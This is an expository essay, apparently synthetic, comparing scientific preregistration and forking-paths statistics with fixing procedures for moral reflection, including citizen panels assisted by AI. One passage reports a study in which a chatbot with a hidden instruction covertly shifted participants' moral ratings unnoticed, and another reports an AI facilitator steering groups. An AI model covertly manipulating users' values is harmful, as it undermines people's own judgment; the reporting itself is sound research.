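# Scientific preregistration as a model for fixing value-reflection procedures in advance

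## Preregistration and moral reflection: the two practices compared

Preregistration is the practice of writing down how a study will be run and analysed before anyone knows its results. Researchers place the plan in a dated public record that nobody can alter afterwards, so that the results cannot shape the method. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) traces the idea to 1878, when the logician Charles Peirce wrote that a scientist should put the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that test it. Medicine was the first field to make preregistration a rule. A US law of 1997 required researchers to register clinical trials, and by 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors had made registration a condition of publication.

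Moral reflection has a similar weakness. People reflecting on a moral question choose what to read, whom to talk to and when to stop, and they may choose differently once they sense what the answer will be. Can they fix the rules of reflection beforehand, as scientists fix an analysis, and then accept the result? This question is practical now that people take ethical dilemmas to chatbots, as discussants in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describe doing.

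### What scientists fix in advance

Researchers usually use a hypothesis test to tell a real pattern from luck. Suppose a researcher gives a cold remedy to one group and a dummy pill to another, and the first group recovers sooner. The researcher assumes that the remedy does nothing (the null hypothesis) and works out how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. That frequency is the p-value. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 makes the result "statistically significant", and the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. Because the p-value is calculated by assuming the remedy does nothing, it is not the probability that the remedy does nothing.

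A test of a useless remedy has a 5% chance of producing a false positive, a significant result where no real effect exists. Twenty independent tests of useless remedies have about a 64% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a reader who hears only about the significant result cannot discount it. *The Preregistration Revolution*, by Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, therefore argues that nobody can interpret a p-value without knowing how many tests the researchers ran. Even an honest count may not be enough, because seeing the data can influence which of many possible tests a researcher runs (the problem of forking paths). *Decisions, decisions*, an article on peer review, describes publication bias as the habit among authors and journals of favouring positive results over negative or inconclusive ones. If twenty laboratories each run one honest test of the same useless remedy,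 a single false positive may be the only result published.

Preregistration addresses these problems by recording researchers' choices before they know the outcome. *Preregistration of Research Plans*, from the editors of the journal Psychological Science, asks for the number and nature of the participants, the materials, procedures and measures, the rules for excluding data, the planned analysis and the predictions, all in a locked, time-stamped file. The editors do not require every detail, and they let researchers depart from the plan if the paper explains why, but they withhold the journal's preregistration badge from plans too vague to show what the researchers had settled beforehand. The most thorough plans can name an analysis for every result the data might show. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025), a paper on economists' use of such documents, likens this to a complete strategy in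 game theory, which supplies a move for every position that could arise.

Preregistration still allows second thoughts. Nosek and colleagues distinguish prediction, which tests an idea against new data, from postdiction, which forms an idea from known data, and they value both. They argue that preregistration keeps the two separate, so that an explanation someone thought of afterwards is not mistaken for a successful prediction.

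A registered report goes further than an ordinary preregistration because it binds the people who will judge the work as well as the researchers. The researchers send their question, methods and analysis plan to a journal before they collect data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. Reviewers later check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Chambers and Tzavella stress that reviewers may not reopen the argument about the methods at this stage, since they now know what the methods produced. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page sets two minimum conditions for the label: review must come before the results, and the journal may withdraw its acceptance only over quality control, failure to follow the protocol or reporting problems that cannot be fixed. An ordinary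 preregistration requires no such review, so researchers can file a poor plan without asking anyone. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested something close to the registered report in 1966, but mainstream journals began to offer the format only in 2013.

### Procedures for revising moral views

A value-reflection procedure is a specified way for a person or group to revise their moral views through information, argument and time. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) makes an ambitious proposal of this kind, in which a superintelligent AI would act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. The AI would act only where those wishes agree.

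Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from his volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and decides on box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, which is his volition. In a harder, moral example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but he actually hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, Fred would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of his volition. In this scheme, an AI predicts where reflection would lead instead of people doing the reflecting. The prediction method is provisional, because humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace it with another.

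*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on what it means to be unsure about morality, has a living person do the reflecting. Each of its reflection procedures combines an environment, which is the set of options open to the person, with a strategy for using them. In the main example, someone retreats to a comfortable house with a superintelligent adviser that tries to stay neutral, simulates conversations with historical figures and sets up experiments in virtual reality. At the end, the person hands over a precise statement of values. The essay concedes that the adviser cannot be wholly neutral, since nobody can do philosophy without some method.

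Philosophers disagree about what an "artificial moral assistant" should do, and *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) maps their positions. At one end, the AI works out the right action and people follow it. This requires choosing an ethical theory when nobody agrees on one, and it may weaken people's own moral abilities. At the other end, the AI helps people deliberate and leaves the judgment to them. One such proposal is a "Socratic" assistant, which supplies considerations and reasoning but doesn't tell people what to do. Fixing a procedure in advance matters for both designs. The plan for the first would mainly cover how the builders specify the AI, while the plan for the second must also cover the people who use it.

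### Reasons to settle the rules first

A person who reflects for a month with no plan and dislikes the conclusion can always find a fault in the method, such as one-sided reading or leading questions from the AI system. Some of these complaints may be correct, but a sincere objection and a pretext look alike when both are raised only after the answer is known. The person can also change the reading list and start again, stopping at the first version whose answer suits them. This can happen without bad faith. Nosek and colleagues point out that researchers misremember their original purposes once they know their results, and someone with no written plan can likewise sincerely but wrongly recall having doubted the reading list all along.

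Yudkowsky foresaw that programmers might be tempted to preview the AI's extrapolated outcome and adjust the process if they disliked it. He compared them to an American of 1800 who previews the year 2000 and might be horrified by some of the changes that later generations count as progress. He thought that adjusting the process to come out "right" would defeat its purpose. They might also try one version after another in search of a congenial answer, which he called gerrymandering, and he proposed a limit of three tries. Choosing among three outcomes gives the chooser log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the result, while choosing among sixteen would give four. He would still let the programmers stop the process, but not steer it.

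A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds a reason for fixing the method in advance that is unrelated to self-deception. People who disagree about an answer may still agree on how to find it. Two physicists who disagree about the electron's mass can both accept the experimental method, and they will accept it more readily before the results support one of them. Afterwards, the other has a motive to dispute the method.

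But procedures can be flawed. A thought experiment on Arbital describes ancient Greeks who build such an AI and refuse on principle to inspect its output, and an unforeseen flaw then ruins their world. If they had looked, they might have caught the flaw, but they might also have overruled a sound result because it lacked glorious deaths in battle. The suggested compromise is a single judge who sees the output and can say only "proceed" or "stop".

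Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, raise a deeper objection. They want AI developers to commit to fixed standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and they warn that a fair negotiation among people with bad values can end up endorsing those values. If they are right, following a plan faithfully does not guarantee a good conclusion. The essay on moral uncertainty raises another objection. Designing a reflection procedure already takes judgment, so it is unclear why someone should trust their judgment about the design but not about the moral question itself. The best reply is only that a designer who does not yet know the answer cannot deliberately bias the design towards it, though the design may contain other errors.

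### Six panels on farmed insects

In an invented example, a public body must decide how much weight the suffering of farmed insects deserves. It convenes six citizen panels, each of which reflects on the question with the help of an AI assistant. Before the first panel meets, the organisers publish a seven-item reflection plan, a value-reflection procedure written down and dated before anyone knows its outcome.

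| Item | What the organisers write down | Nearest counterpart in a preregistered study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wording of the question | "Does the suffering of farmed insects deserve substantial weight in farming law?" | Hypothesis |
| 2. Participants | Six panels of 15 adults, chosen by lottery | Number and nature of participants |
| 3. Materials and their order | A briefing on the evidence for insect pain, then one on insect farming, then arguments on both sides | Stimulus materials |
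| 4. AI model and instructions | One named model version and the full text of its instructions, which tell it to ask questions and recommend no view | Procedure |
| 5. Recording of judgments | A private yes-or-no vote before the first session and after the last; a panel endorses the view if at least eight members finally vote yes | Measures |
| 6. Stopping point | The end of the second day, whatever the state of the discussion | Rule for ending data collection |
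| 7. Verdict rule | Adopt the view if at least four of the six panels endorse it | Planned analysis and significance threshold |

The panels follow the established model of the deliberative mini-public, in which a small group chosen by lottery discusses a public question on behalf of a larger population. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), the smaller ones often have 15 people and last a day or two. The lottery draws only from people who agree to take part, so who is on a panel still depends on who volunteers.

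A real experiment comes close to the first six items. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three. Everyone read a neutral briefing on one of three disputed policies and stated a position. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, help them separate what they knew from what they assumed, and explore how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing or watched an unrelated video. The groups then discussed the policy. Discussion quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher after the chatbot sessions than after the video, and 0.27 higher than after solitary writing. These gains are modest, and the AI model behind the chatbot also scored the discussions, although the researchers checked its scores against a second model and a sample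 of human ratings. People who reflected with the chatbot changed their opinions before the group discussion, whereas the others changed theirs after it. This bears directly on items 5 and 6, because it shows that when organisers record a judgment affects what they find. Li and colleagues did not need a verdict rule, since they were measuring the quality of the discussion, not which side was right.

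The AI's instructions belong in the plan because small changes to them can move moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of short scenarios on a nine-point scale and then discussed them with a chatbot. For half the scenarios, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to push the rating down if it was above five and up if it was below. Among the 26 participants with low ratings to raise, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of scenarios discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly. The sample was small and young. The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift by chance, but the researchers report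 extra analyses that rule this explanation out. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that they did not notice the push.

Panel members' satisfaction is a poor check on the assistant. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a pair of studies in which 879 people divided real charity money in groups of three, participants preferred discussions with an AI facilitator and praised its inclusiveness. But participation was no more equal than without it, and the facilitator measurably steered the groups. The votes in item 5 are also limited, because they don't show why a member's vote changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can weaken people's hold on their own judgment, distinguishes a user who weighs the AI's perspective and comes to recognise the new view as their own from one who simply adopts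 the AI's values, but both would vote the same way.

The verdict rule looks like a significance threshold, but it lacks the error rate that makes such a threshold meaningful. If the panels were independent and each had an even chance of endorsing the view, four or more of the six would endorse it 34% of the time (22 of 64 equally likely combinations). Requiring five would cut that to 11%, and requiring all six to under 2%. But even chances are an odd null hypothesis, because nobody supposes that citizens vote at random on insect suffering. The panels are also not fully independent, because all six read the same briefings in the same order and consult the same model. A slant in any of these could lead them to agree.

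## How choices made after seeing the data produce false findings

A 5% significance threshold keeps the false positive rate at 5% only for a single test that the researcher chose before seeing the data. A researcher who runs independent tests on k useless remedies has a 1 − 0.95ᵏ chance of finding at least one that seems to work. That chance is 5% for one remedy and rises to 22.6% for five and 51.2% for fourteen.

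Tests on a single dataset are rarely independent because they all use data from the same participants. If one analysis produces a false positive by chance, a similar analysis probably will too, so the formula for independent tests overstates the overall risk of a false positive. Simulation gives a more realistic estimate.

### Four ordinary choices

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect. They drew the data for each group of 20 participants at random from the same distribution, so any significant difference between groups was a false positive. They then allowed themselves some freedom in the analysis. In 15,000 simulated samples, they counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave a significant result.

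| What the researcher leaves open | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Whether to report one outcome measure, a related one, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| (b) Whether to add 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| (c) Whether to adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| (d) Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% | 2.8% |
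| (a) and (b) together | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| (a), (b) and (c) together | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Choices that look harmless alone compound because a researcher can combine every option for one with every option for the others. Three ways to treat the outcome, two sample sizes, three ways to handle gender and four ways to compare the conditions make 72 possible analyses. Even at the stricter threshold of 0.01, a researcher free to make all four choices after seeing the data gets a false positive more than a fifth of the time.

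Simmons and colleagues attribute such flexibility to a wish for significant results combined with real uncertainty about the right analysis, not to bad faith. They looked at how researchers discarded implausible reaction times in about 30 articles in one psychology journal. Some researchers threw out responses faster than 100 milliseconds, others those faster than 300, and the cutoff for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Each of these rules is reasonable, so a researcher can sincerely defend whichever one produces the better result.

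"False-Positive Psychology" used the freedom researchers have in their choices to produce an impossible finding, that listening to a song made people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece and then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were on average nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.040. The participants were real and the statistical method was legitimate.

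Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) says that many later articles have quoted this work as a sign that false positives are common in published psychology. The simulations alone cannot support that conclusion, because the 61% applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms to study an effect that does not exist. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how many researchers behave this way and how many of their hypotheses are true.

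### Stopping when the result pleases

Choice (b) in the table is a mild case of optional stopping, which means collecting data in batches, testing after each one and stopping once the result is significant. When there is no real effect, the p-value keeps fluctuating as data accumulate and sometimes falls below 0.05. Repeated testing therefore produces more false positives than testing once at a fixed sample size, because the researcher stops the first time this happens and doesn't see the p-value rise again.

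Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 participants per group, tests after each further participant per group, and stops at a significant result or at 50 per group. This researcher gets a false positive 22.1% of the time. Testing only after every 20 additional participants per group lowers the rate to 12.7%, and also starting with 20 per group lowers it to 10.4%. Many scientists told them that this practice has a trivial effect on the error rate, and in a survey they cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to it. Simmons and colleagues also show that an effect that is significant in a small sample can lose significance in a larger one, contrary to a common intuition. In one simulated run of up to 70 participants per group, the p-value falls below the significance threshold and then rises back above it.

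"False-Positive Psychology" recommends that researchers decide before they begin when they will stop collecting data, and report that rule. The particular rule hardly matters as long as it doesn't depend on how the results are turning out. Researchers could stop at 100 observations, or collect as many as they can before the end of the semester.

### How a single test can go wrong

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one test can have the same problem as one who tries several analyses or repeats the same one. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the analyst's choices, such as whom to exclude and which groups to compare. In a preregistered study, the analyst settles φ before the data exist. In what they call fishing, the analyst computes the test under many different φ and reports the best result. In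 a third case, T(y; φ(y)), the analyst runs a single test but would have made other choices if the data had looked different. Researchers who truthfully deny fishing often assume this shows that they settled φ in advance, but they may not have settled it until they saw the data.

One of their examples is a 2013 study in which the psychologists Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink than women at other points in the menstrual cycle. When Gelman criticised it, Beall and Tracy answered that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, which came from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept this, and their criticism does not depend on doubting it. They argue that the hypothesis was compatible with many different tests:

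- **Colours.** Beall and Tracy combined red and pink, but an effect for only one of the colours would also have fitted their theory.
- **Days.** They counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all the other days. A US government health site puts the most fertile days between 10 and 17. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and ignored the rest.
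- **Samples.** They found the pattern among both college students and adults recruited online. Had it appeared in only one group, the difference in age would have supplied an explanation.
- **Exclusions.** Their inclusion rule required women to be more than five days from the onset of menstruation, but they kept 9 of the 24 women in the second sample who failed it.

If the women in the first days of the cycle had also worn a lot of red, the result would have been weaker. Beall and Tracy could then have left those days out, as the other study did, and truthfully said they were following the literature, without feeling that they had made a choice.

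Even a single test can have an inflated false positive rate if the researcher chooses it after seeing the data. Suppose that fertility has no effect on clothing, and that a researcher has two samples of the same size with equally noisy data. The researcher notices a bigger gap in one, thinks of a good reason why the effect should appear there, and runs a single test on that sample at the 5% level. The test will be significant whenever at least one of the samples would have given a significant result, which happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. Testing both samples and hiding the worse result would produce the same error rate.

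Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on p-values must consider how they would have analysed data they never saw, because a p-value depends on the other results that chance might have produced. They admit that it may seem unfair to criticise people for these hypothetical analyses. They add that the problem of fitting the analysis to the data would be minor in a large study of a big effect with precise measurements. They worry most about small samples and noisy measures, where luck can produce many patterns for a flexible analyst to notice.

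### One hypothesis, 73 teams

Gelman and Loken can only guess what Beall and Tracy would have done with different data. Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) studied analysts' choices more directly in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data included immigration figures and an international survey covering 31 countries, with six questions on government's responsibility for matters such as pensions and health care. Every researcher who finished became a coauthor whatever the result, which removed the usual incentive to find something striking. The teams submitted their analysis plans before running their models, though they could revise them later.

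The answers still diverged widely. Of the teams' 1,253 estimates, a little over half did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. No two statistical models were identical.

Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain why the estimates differed. They identified 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which survey questions to use, and checked how well these predicted the estimates. The design decisions accounted for 2.6% of the variance and the researchers' own characteristics for at most 1.2%, which left about 95% unexplained. Because the teams shared a hypothesis and a core of common data, the differences must still have come largely from what the teams did, but their choices interacted in ways too particular for the statistical summary to capture. Breznau and colleagues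 also ran a multiverse analysis, which tries every combination of a set of defensible choices, and even there the choices explained only about 16% of the variance.

The teams' written conclusions were only loosely related to their statistical results. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration (the share of immigrants in the population and the yearly change), so the 73 teams gave 89 verdicts. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged in 12 that the data could not test it. The proportion of a team's own results that statistically supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in those conclusions. Part of the reason is that nobody had given the teams a rule for reaching a verdict, so each decided for itself what counted as support, and "reject" could mean anything from evidence of no effect to an inconclusive result.

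The teams had filed plans, so this was not mainly caused by people choosing analyses for the results they gave. A plan can stop a team from picking among analyses after seeing the results, but other analyses may still be just as reasonable as the one it chose.

The immigration question may be unusually open to different analyses. Breznau and colleagues say they don't know how far their findings extend to other topics, and note that experiments often involve fewer decisions. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reports reanalyses of 110 articles from leading journals, in which researchers varied the published analyses. Of the statistically significant estimates, 72% stayed significant and kept the same direction, and the median reanalysis gave an effect 99% as large as the original. These figures are reassuring but not decisive, because people who alter a published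 analysis may well stay closer to it than teams who start from scratch, and no reanalysis can undo a choice that shaped the data, such as when to stop collecting them.

### Whether analysts' prior views steer their choices

Breznau and colleagues found that neither the researchers' expertise nor their attitudes to immigration predicted the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reversed part of that finding. They used the answers the same teams had given when asked, before the analysis began, whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate that it raises support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to estimate that it lowers support. The gap between the two groups' estimates was as large as the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates.

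They locate the mechanism in five design choices:

1. whether to merge the survey questions into one measure
2. whether to count immigrants already present or yearly arrivals
3. whether to model variation between countries and years separately
4. whether to use every country
5. whether to include the 2016 survey

Together these choices account for 68% of the gap. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive.

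Borjas and Breznau say that the earlier analysis missed the effect of ideology because it held the design choices constant. If ideology affects results through those choices, holding them constant hides its effect, much as a study of smoking would miss most of the harm if it compared only people with equally damaged lungs.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the result but argued that it depends on a coding error, which effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradict the ideology hypothesis. When they corrected the error, the effect was no longer significant. Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a newsletter post about their comment, explains that the effect appears only after adjusting for the researchers' academic disciplines, which drops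 any team whose mix of disciplines is unique. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error false and see nothing to correct.

This argument has itself become a case of forking paths, because the result depends on which versions of the analysis each pair of researchers considered reasonable. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions and found a significant link in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found one in only 3. Before any adjustment, the average estimates of the two kinds of team barely differed (0.014 against −0.019). Only 9 of the 71 teams were anti-immigration, so a few unusual teams could strongly affect the result. Borjas and Breznau call the evidence exploratory. This dataset does not establish that prior views steer analytical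 choices, though it is plausible that they do.

### Rubin's objection

In *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, Rubin (2017) argues that forking paths are a serious problem only under one interpretation of statistics. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson treated the 5% threshold as a limit on errors over a long run of repeated studies, and that limit no longer holds if the analyst would choose different tests in different repetitions. Ronald Fisher read a p-value as a measure of the evidence in the data at hand. On his reading, only tests the analyst performed are relevant. Tests that the analyst might have run are also irrelevant in Bayesian statistics, which uses data to update a prior degree of belief.

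Rubin also distinguishes choices made to get a significant result from neutral rules, such as "if the scores are badly skewed, transform them before testing". Even neutral rules create forking paths, he argues. Three such rules can lead to eight different tests, and he calculates that these raise the long-run error rate from 5% to 33.66%. Preregistering the rules wouldn't help, in his view, because the data would still determine which test is run. A plan with no such rules would prevent researchers from adapting their analysis to the data.

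The 33.66% figure is 1 − 0.95⁸, the chance that at least one of eight independent tests comes out significant. But the researcher runs only one of the eight in each repetition. If the rule that picks the test ignores whether the result will be significant, and each test has a 5% error rate on the samples it applies to, the long-run error rate is an average of the eight rates, which is also 5%. Neutral rules are therefore much less dangerous than Rubin suggests. The harm comes from choices that depend on the result, as in the example of the researcher who tests whichever sample shows the bigger gap.

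His point about rigid plans is stronger. In a comment on Gelman's post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, a reader with long experience of Bayesian statistics describes a tumour study whose results varied strongly with the day of the biopsy. Laboratory staff had left Friday's samples in the freezer until Monday. The reader had checked for such an effect without expecting one, and doubts that anyone would have preregistered the check.

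Four years earlier, Gelman and Loken had considered a version of the claim that Fisherian and Bayesian readers can ignore forking paths. They imagine a researcher who concedes that different data would have led to a different analysis, but says that a paper should report what its authors found. They sympathise, but insist that this researcher must give up the claim that chance alone would produce so extreme a result less than 5% of the time. The researcher can still weigh the observed pattern in a Bayesian way, but that requires a defensible prior.

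Gelman and Loken's example is a 2011 study by the psychologist Bem, in which students guessed the future position of erotic pictures on a screen and were right 53.1% of the time, with a p-value of 0.01. If every true success rate from 0% to 100% were equally likely beforehand, the data would make it more than 99% probable that the students could do better than chance. Gelman and Loken reject that assumption because no earlier experiment had consistently produced such a success rate. Independent trials later failed to replicate Bem's results.

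## Choices that change the outcome of moral reflection

People can steer moral reflection towards an answer they like, even though moral views have no p-values and philosophers disagree about whether ethics contains countable errors. How much this matters depends on how many open choices reflection involves and how often those choices change the result.

### The open choices in reflective equilibrium

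Reflective equilibrium, the dominant method in moral philosophy, means going back and forth between moral principles and judgments about particular cases, revising each until they fit together. The political philosopher John Rawls named it. Suppose someone believes that causing severe pain for a trivial benefit is wrong, and sees nothing wrong with boiling silkworms alive to make scarves. If new evidence then persuades them that silkworms feel pain, they can decide that boiling silkworms is wrong, or narrow the principle, perhaps to animals with richer mental lives. If they narrow it, they have to check that the new version doesn't permit something terrible, such as hurting newborn babies.

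The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes how much the method leaves to the person using it, beginning with which judgments to admit. Rawls wanted only "considered" judgments, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also let them discard judgments they had little confidence in. David Lewis would have admitted every opinion. The choice can decide the outcome, as in the entry's example of a person with far-right commitments who also feels some pull towards equality and liberty, but without much confidence. Rawls's filter would remove the judgments favouring equality and liberty, which might have led this person to a different view.

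People must also decide which principles to compare. In narrow reflective equilibrium, they look for principles that fit their initial judgments and correct those judgments only slightly. In wide reflective equilibrium, they consider every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology. Nobody can do all of this, and Rawls compared his theory of justice with only a few familiar rivals. Whoever chooses the principles to compare therefore has some influence over which one is accepted.

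When a principle and a judgment conflict, reflective equilibrium requires only that they end up agreeing. A philosopher can "bite the bullet" by keeping the principle and giving up the judgment, or keep the judgment and amend the principle. Catherine Elgin presumes in favour of a person's initial convictions. Michael DePaul thinks reflection may overturn them completely, as when a reader of Marx or Nietzsche undergoes a moral conversion.

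Finally, people must decide when to stop reflecting. No one can reach the ideal equilibrium, so everyone stops early, and Rawls regarded even firm convictions as only "provisional fixed points". People can therefore always justify reading one more argument if they dislike their current equilibrium, or stopping if they like it. This is much like a researcher collecting data until the result is significant.

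### A model that makes the choices explicit

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a procedure that a computer can run. They represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the logical links between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. Their theory is a consistent set of sentences, the principles, from which others follow. The computer scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

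- **Account** is how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. The score falls for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and for each implication that the person doesn't accept.
- **Systematicity** is high when a few principles imply many sentences.
- **Faithfulness** is how well the current commitments preserve the initial ones. Dropping or denying an initial commitment lowers the score, but adding new commitments costs nothing.

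The overall score is a weighted sum, Z = α_A·(account) + α_S·(systematicity) + α_F·(faithfulness), where the three weights are zero or more and add up to one. Reflection then proceeds in steps:

1. The simulated person starts with some initial commitments.
2. Holding the commitments still, the computer finds the theory that gives the highest score.
3. Holding that theory still, it finds the commitments that give the highest score.
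4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until neither changes anything.

The score never falls, and the number of combinations is finite, so the process always stops. But it may stop before it reaches the best combination, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues call a combination a "full" reflective equilibrium only if it has the highest possible score and its theory implies every commitment and nothing else.

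*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) simulates a person reflecting on a small example based on the trolley problem. The person starts with three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages, a bystander may switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one worker instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The person then considers the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle agrees with the first and third judgments but forbids switching the trolley. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the person adopts the principle and reverses the judgment about the switch.

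Other weights could lead to a different outcome. Someone who cared a lot about faithfulness and very little about systematicity would do better to keep all three judgments as separate principles. Reflective equilibrium doesn't specify which weights to use. In the model, the weights are visible numbers, but a person reflecting informally may never notice that they have set any.

### Whether simulated thinkers agree

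Freivogel used the model to test the old objection that reflective equilibrium lets people with different starting points end up anywhere. He generated 13,000 small topics at random, each with seven sentences and their negations, and gave each topic two random sets of initial commitments. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium. In 10,440 of these, the starting point led to just one full equilibrium. In the other 3,181 (23%), the same commitments and weights could lead to several, because the computer broke ties between options at random.

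Agreement between two simulated people was rarer. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person had a single equilibrium, only 648 (27%) reached the same one. By a looser test, whether two people's views could be combined without contradiction, reflection raised agreement from 7% of pairs to 31%.

In another set of runs, Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible starting positions on each of 30 topics. For a typical topic, 870 of them reached a full equilibrium, and these led to only 22 different final positions, so the procedure excluded most combinations of views. But for every sentence in every topic, at least one starting position led to accepting it and another to rejecting it.

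The weights also affected how often pairs reached the same equilibrium. Across five weightings, the share ranged from 15%, when systematicity counted for little, to 34%, when it counted for most. Freivogel suggests that demanding simple, far-reaching theories leads to more agreement because few theories meet that demand. He chose his main weighting because it often produced full equilibria, and he left out the runs that produced none, so the figures describe successful reflection. His simulated people never talk to one another. He expects real people to reconsider when they discover that they disagree, which might increase agreement or polarise them.

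The broader tests in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) make it harder to generalise from these numbers. They compared four versions of the model over a wide range of weights and starting points. All four were good at removing contradictions, but few of their end points were full equilibria. Performance depended so heavily on the set-up that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about which version is best.

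These simulated thinkers see the whole topic at once, whereas real people usually meet one case at a time. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models this one-at-a-time process. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how many features may differ before the principle no longer applies. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent reaches what the paper calls a "choice point" and can suppress the intuition, change the central case, change the tolerance, or postpone the case.

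One example shows how a small choice can have lasting effects. An agent's principle accepts any case that differs from a central case, YYYN, in at most one feature. The agent then meets NYYY, which seems acceptable but differs in two. Moving the central case to either NYYN or YYYY would solve the problem, and both changes are equally small. But the two new principles disagree about later cases such as NNYN, which differs from NYYN in one feature and from YYYY in three.

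Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran groups of ten agents through this process and counted the different equilibria they reached. Groups whose agents began with different principles reached nearly ten. Agents who all began with the same principle still tended to diverge, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each added intuition could conflict with the principle. The groups converged well only if the agents also considered the cases in the same order, had the same proportion of intuitive cases, ranked the features in the same way and preferred the same ways of resolving conflicts. Even then, a little randomness in how they resolved conflicts could make them diverge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter doubt that real people ever share so much.

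Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their model so that every agent was sure to reach an equilibrium, and they argue that real people would find convergence harder. That doesn't quite follow, because their agents can never reopen a case once they have classified it, so an early accident constrains everything afterwards. Real people can go back, and they can also compare notes, which Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect would help a great deal. The result still matters for anyone who fixes a procedure in advance, because it shows that two people can start from the same view and follow the same instructions without error, yet reach different conclusions because the instructions left some choices open.

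### Judgments that change by themselves

The simulated agents at least have definite starting judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested whether people do. Their participants, recruited online and nearly all British, read six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They rated each action on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

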